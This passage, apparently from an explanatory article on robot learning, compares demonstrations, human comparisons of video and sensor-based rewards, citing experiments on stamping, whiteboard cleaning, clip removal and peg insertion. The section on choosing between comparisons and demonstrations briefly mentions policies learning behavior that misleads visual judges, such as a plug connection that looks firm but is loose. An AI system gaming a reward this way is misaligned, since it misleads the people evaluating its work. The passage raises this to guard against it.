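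In the stamping task, the robot had to stamp anything from a single sheet of paper to a stack about 5 centimeters high. Zhang and colleagues say that the height can't be judged by sight, so the robot has to feel when the stamp meets the paper. That may be true of small differences seen from their camera angles, but a side view could surely show the difference between one sheet and a 5-centimeter stack. Some of the drop from 85% to 20% may therefore come from the policy's poor use of its images.

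Success alone can be a misleading measure. Both versions cleaned the whiteboard every time, but the average force differed from the expert's by 7.16 newtons without force readings and 4.59 newtons with them, a difference that a judge who saw only the clean board would have missed.

### When a new sensor makes the policy worse

A touch sensor can also lower success if the policy handles its signal badly. In *CONTACT*, Saka, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with cameras and a GelSight sensor, the kind of soft pad used in the grasping study, to take objects apart. They gave some policies the pad's raw images and others a force map that software had computed from the pad's readings.

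The force map raised success at releasing a plastic clip from 15% with cameras alone to 55%. The raw images raised it to 45%, but giving the policy both signals raised it to only 20%. On a task that involved pressing a flexible tab, the force map raised success from 70% to 75%, while the raw images reduced it to 5%. Each result comes from only 20 trials, but the fall from 70% to 5% is too large to be due to chance alone. The force map helped by presenting the same measurements in a more usable form, as cropping does for a video.

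Dogan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Touch*, found a similar effect in the simulated LIBERO tasks. Drawing an arrow on the camera images for each finger's contact raised average success by 15.7 points. Adding a numerical summary of the contact forces to the robot's record of its own position lowered it by 5.7 points. The two signals were not identical, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the contact was shown. But the drop in success must have come from the policy or its training, as with the extra cameras in the chair task.

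Demonstrations also have to show the robot how to use the information. In another experiment on the peg task, Chang and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on three sets of about 2,000 simulated demonstrations. The robot's estimate of the hole's position was off by about 8 millimeters on average, but its cameras could help it detect the error.

- When the demonstrator, itself a policy, could not detect the error, the trained robot succeeded 31.5% of the time.
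- When the demonstrator knew the error and corrected for it, the robot succeeded 88.7% of the time.
- When Chang and colleagues took demonstrations made without any error and rewrote the recorded positions and commands to include one, the robot succeeded 95.8% of the time.

The robot had the same cameras and force readings in all three cases, but the first set gave it no examples of using them to correct the error.

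### Choosing between comparisons and demonstrations

For tasks such as fitting a tight plug, demonstrations are usually better than comparisons of ordinary video if the operator can feel the contact, the equipment records it and the robot has a similar sensor. Training on the video comparisons would reward the robot for any connection that looks firm, even if it is loose.

Comparisons make more sense when people can recognize good behavior but can't perform it, as with the simulated backflip. They also suit choices about visible style, such as whether a robot should move faster or more smoothly. The recording still has to show what matters, and developers should keep checking for new behavior that misleads the judges as the policy changes. Developers can also start with demonstrations and then use comparisons to improve on the demonstrator.

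If an instrument can measure the result directly, basing the robot's reward on that measurement may be better than asking a judge. Training with the simulator's measure of drawer opening produced more successes than training with either visual reward, without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. The measurement still has to cover everything that matters, because rewarding a robot only for a clean whiteboard does not teach it to press gently.

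Sometimes neither human comparisons nor demonstrations contain the necessary information, for example when the operator can't feel the contact forces and only a camera records the work. Adding a force sensor and letting the operator feel its readings would then be a better first step than switching from comparisons to demonstrations.
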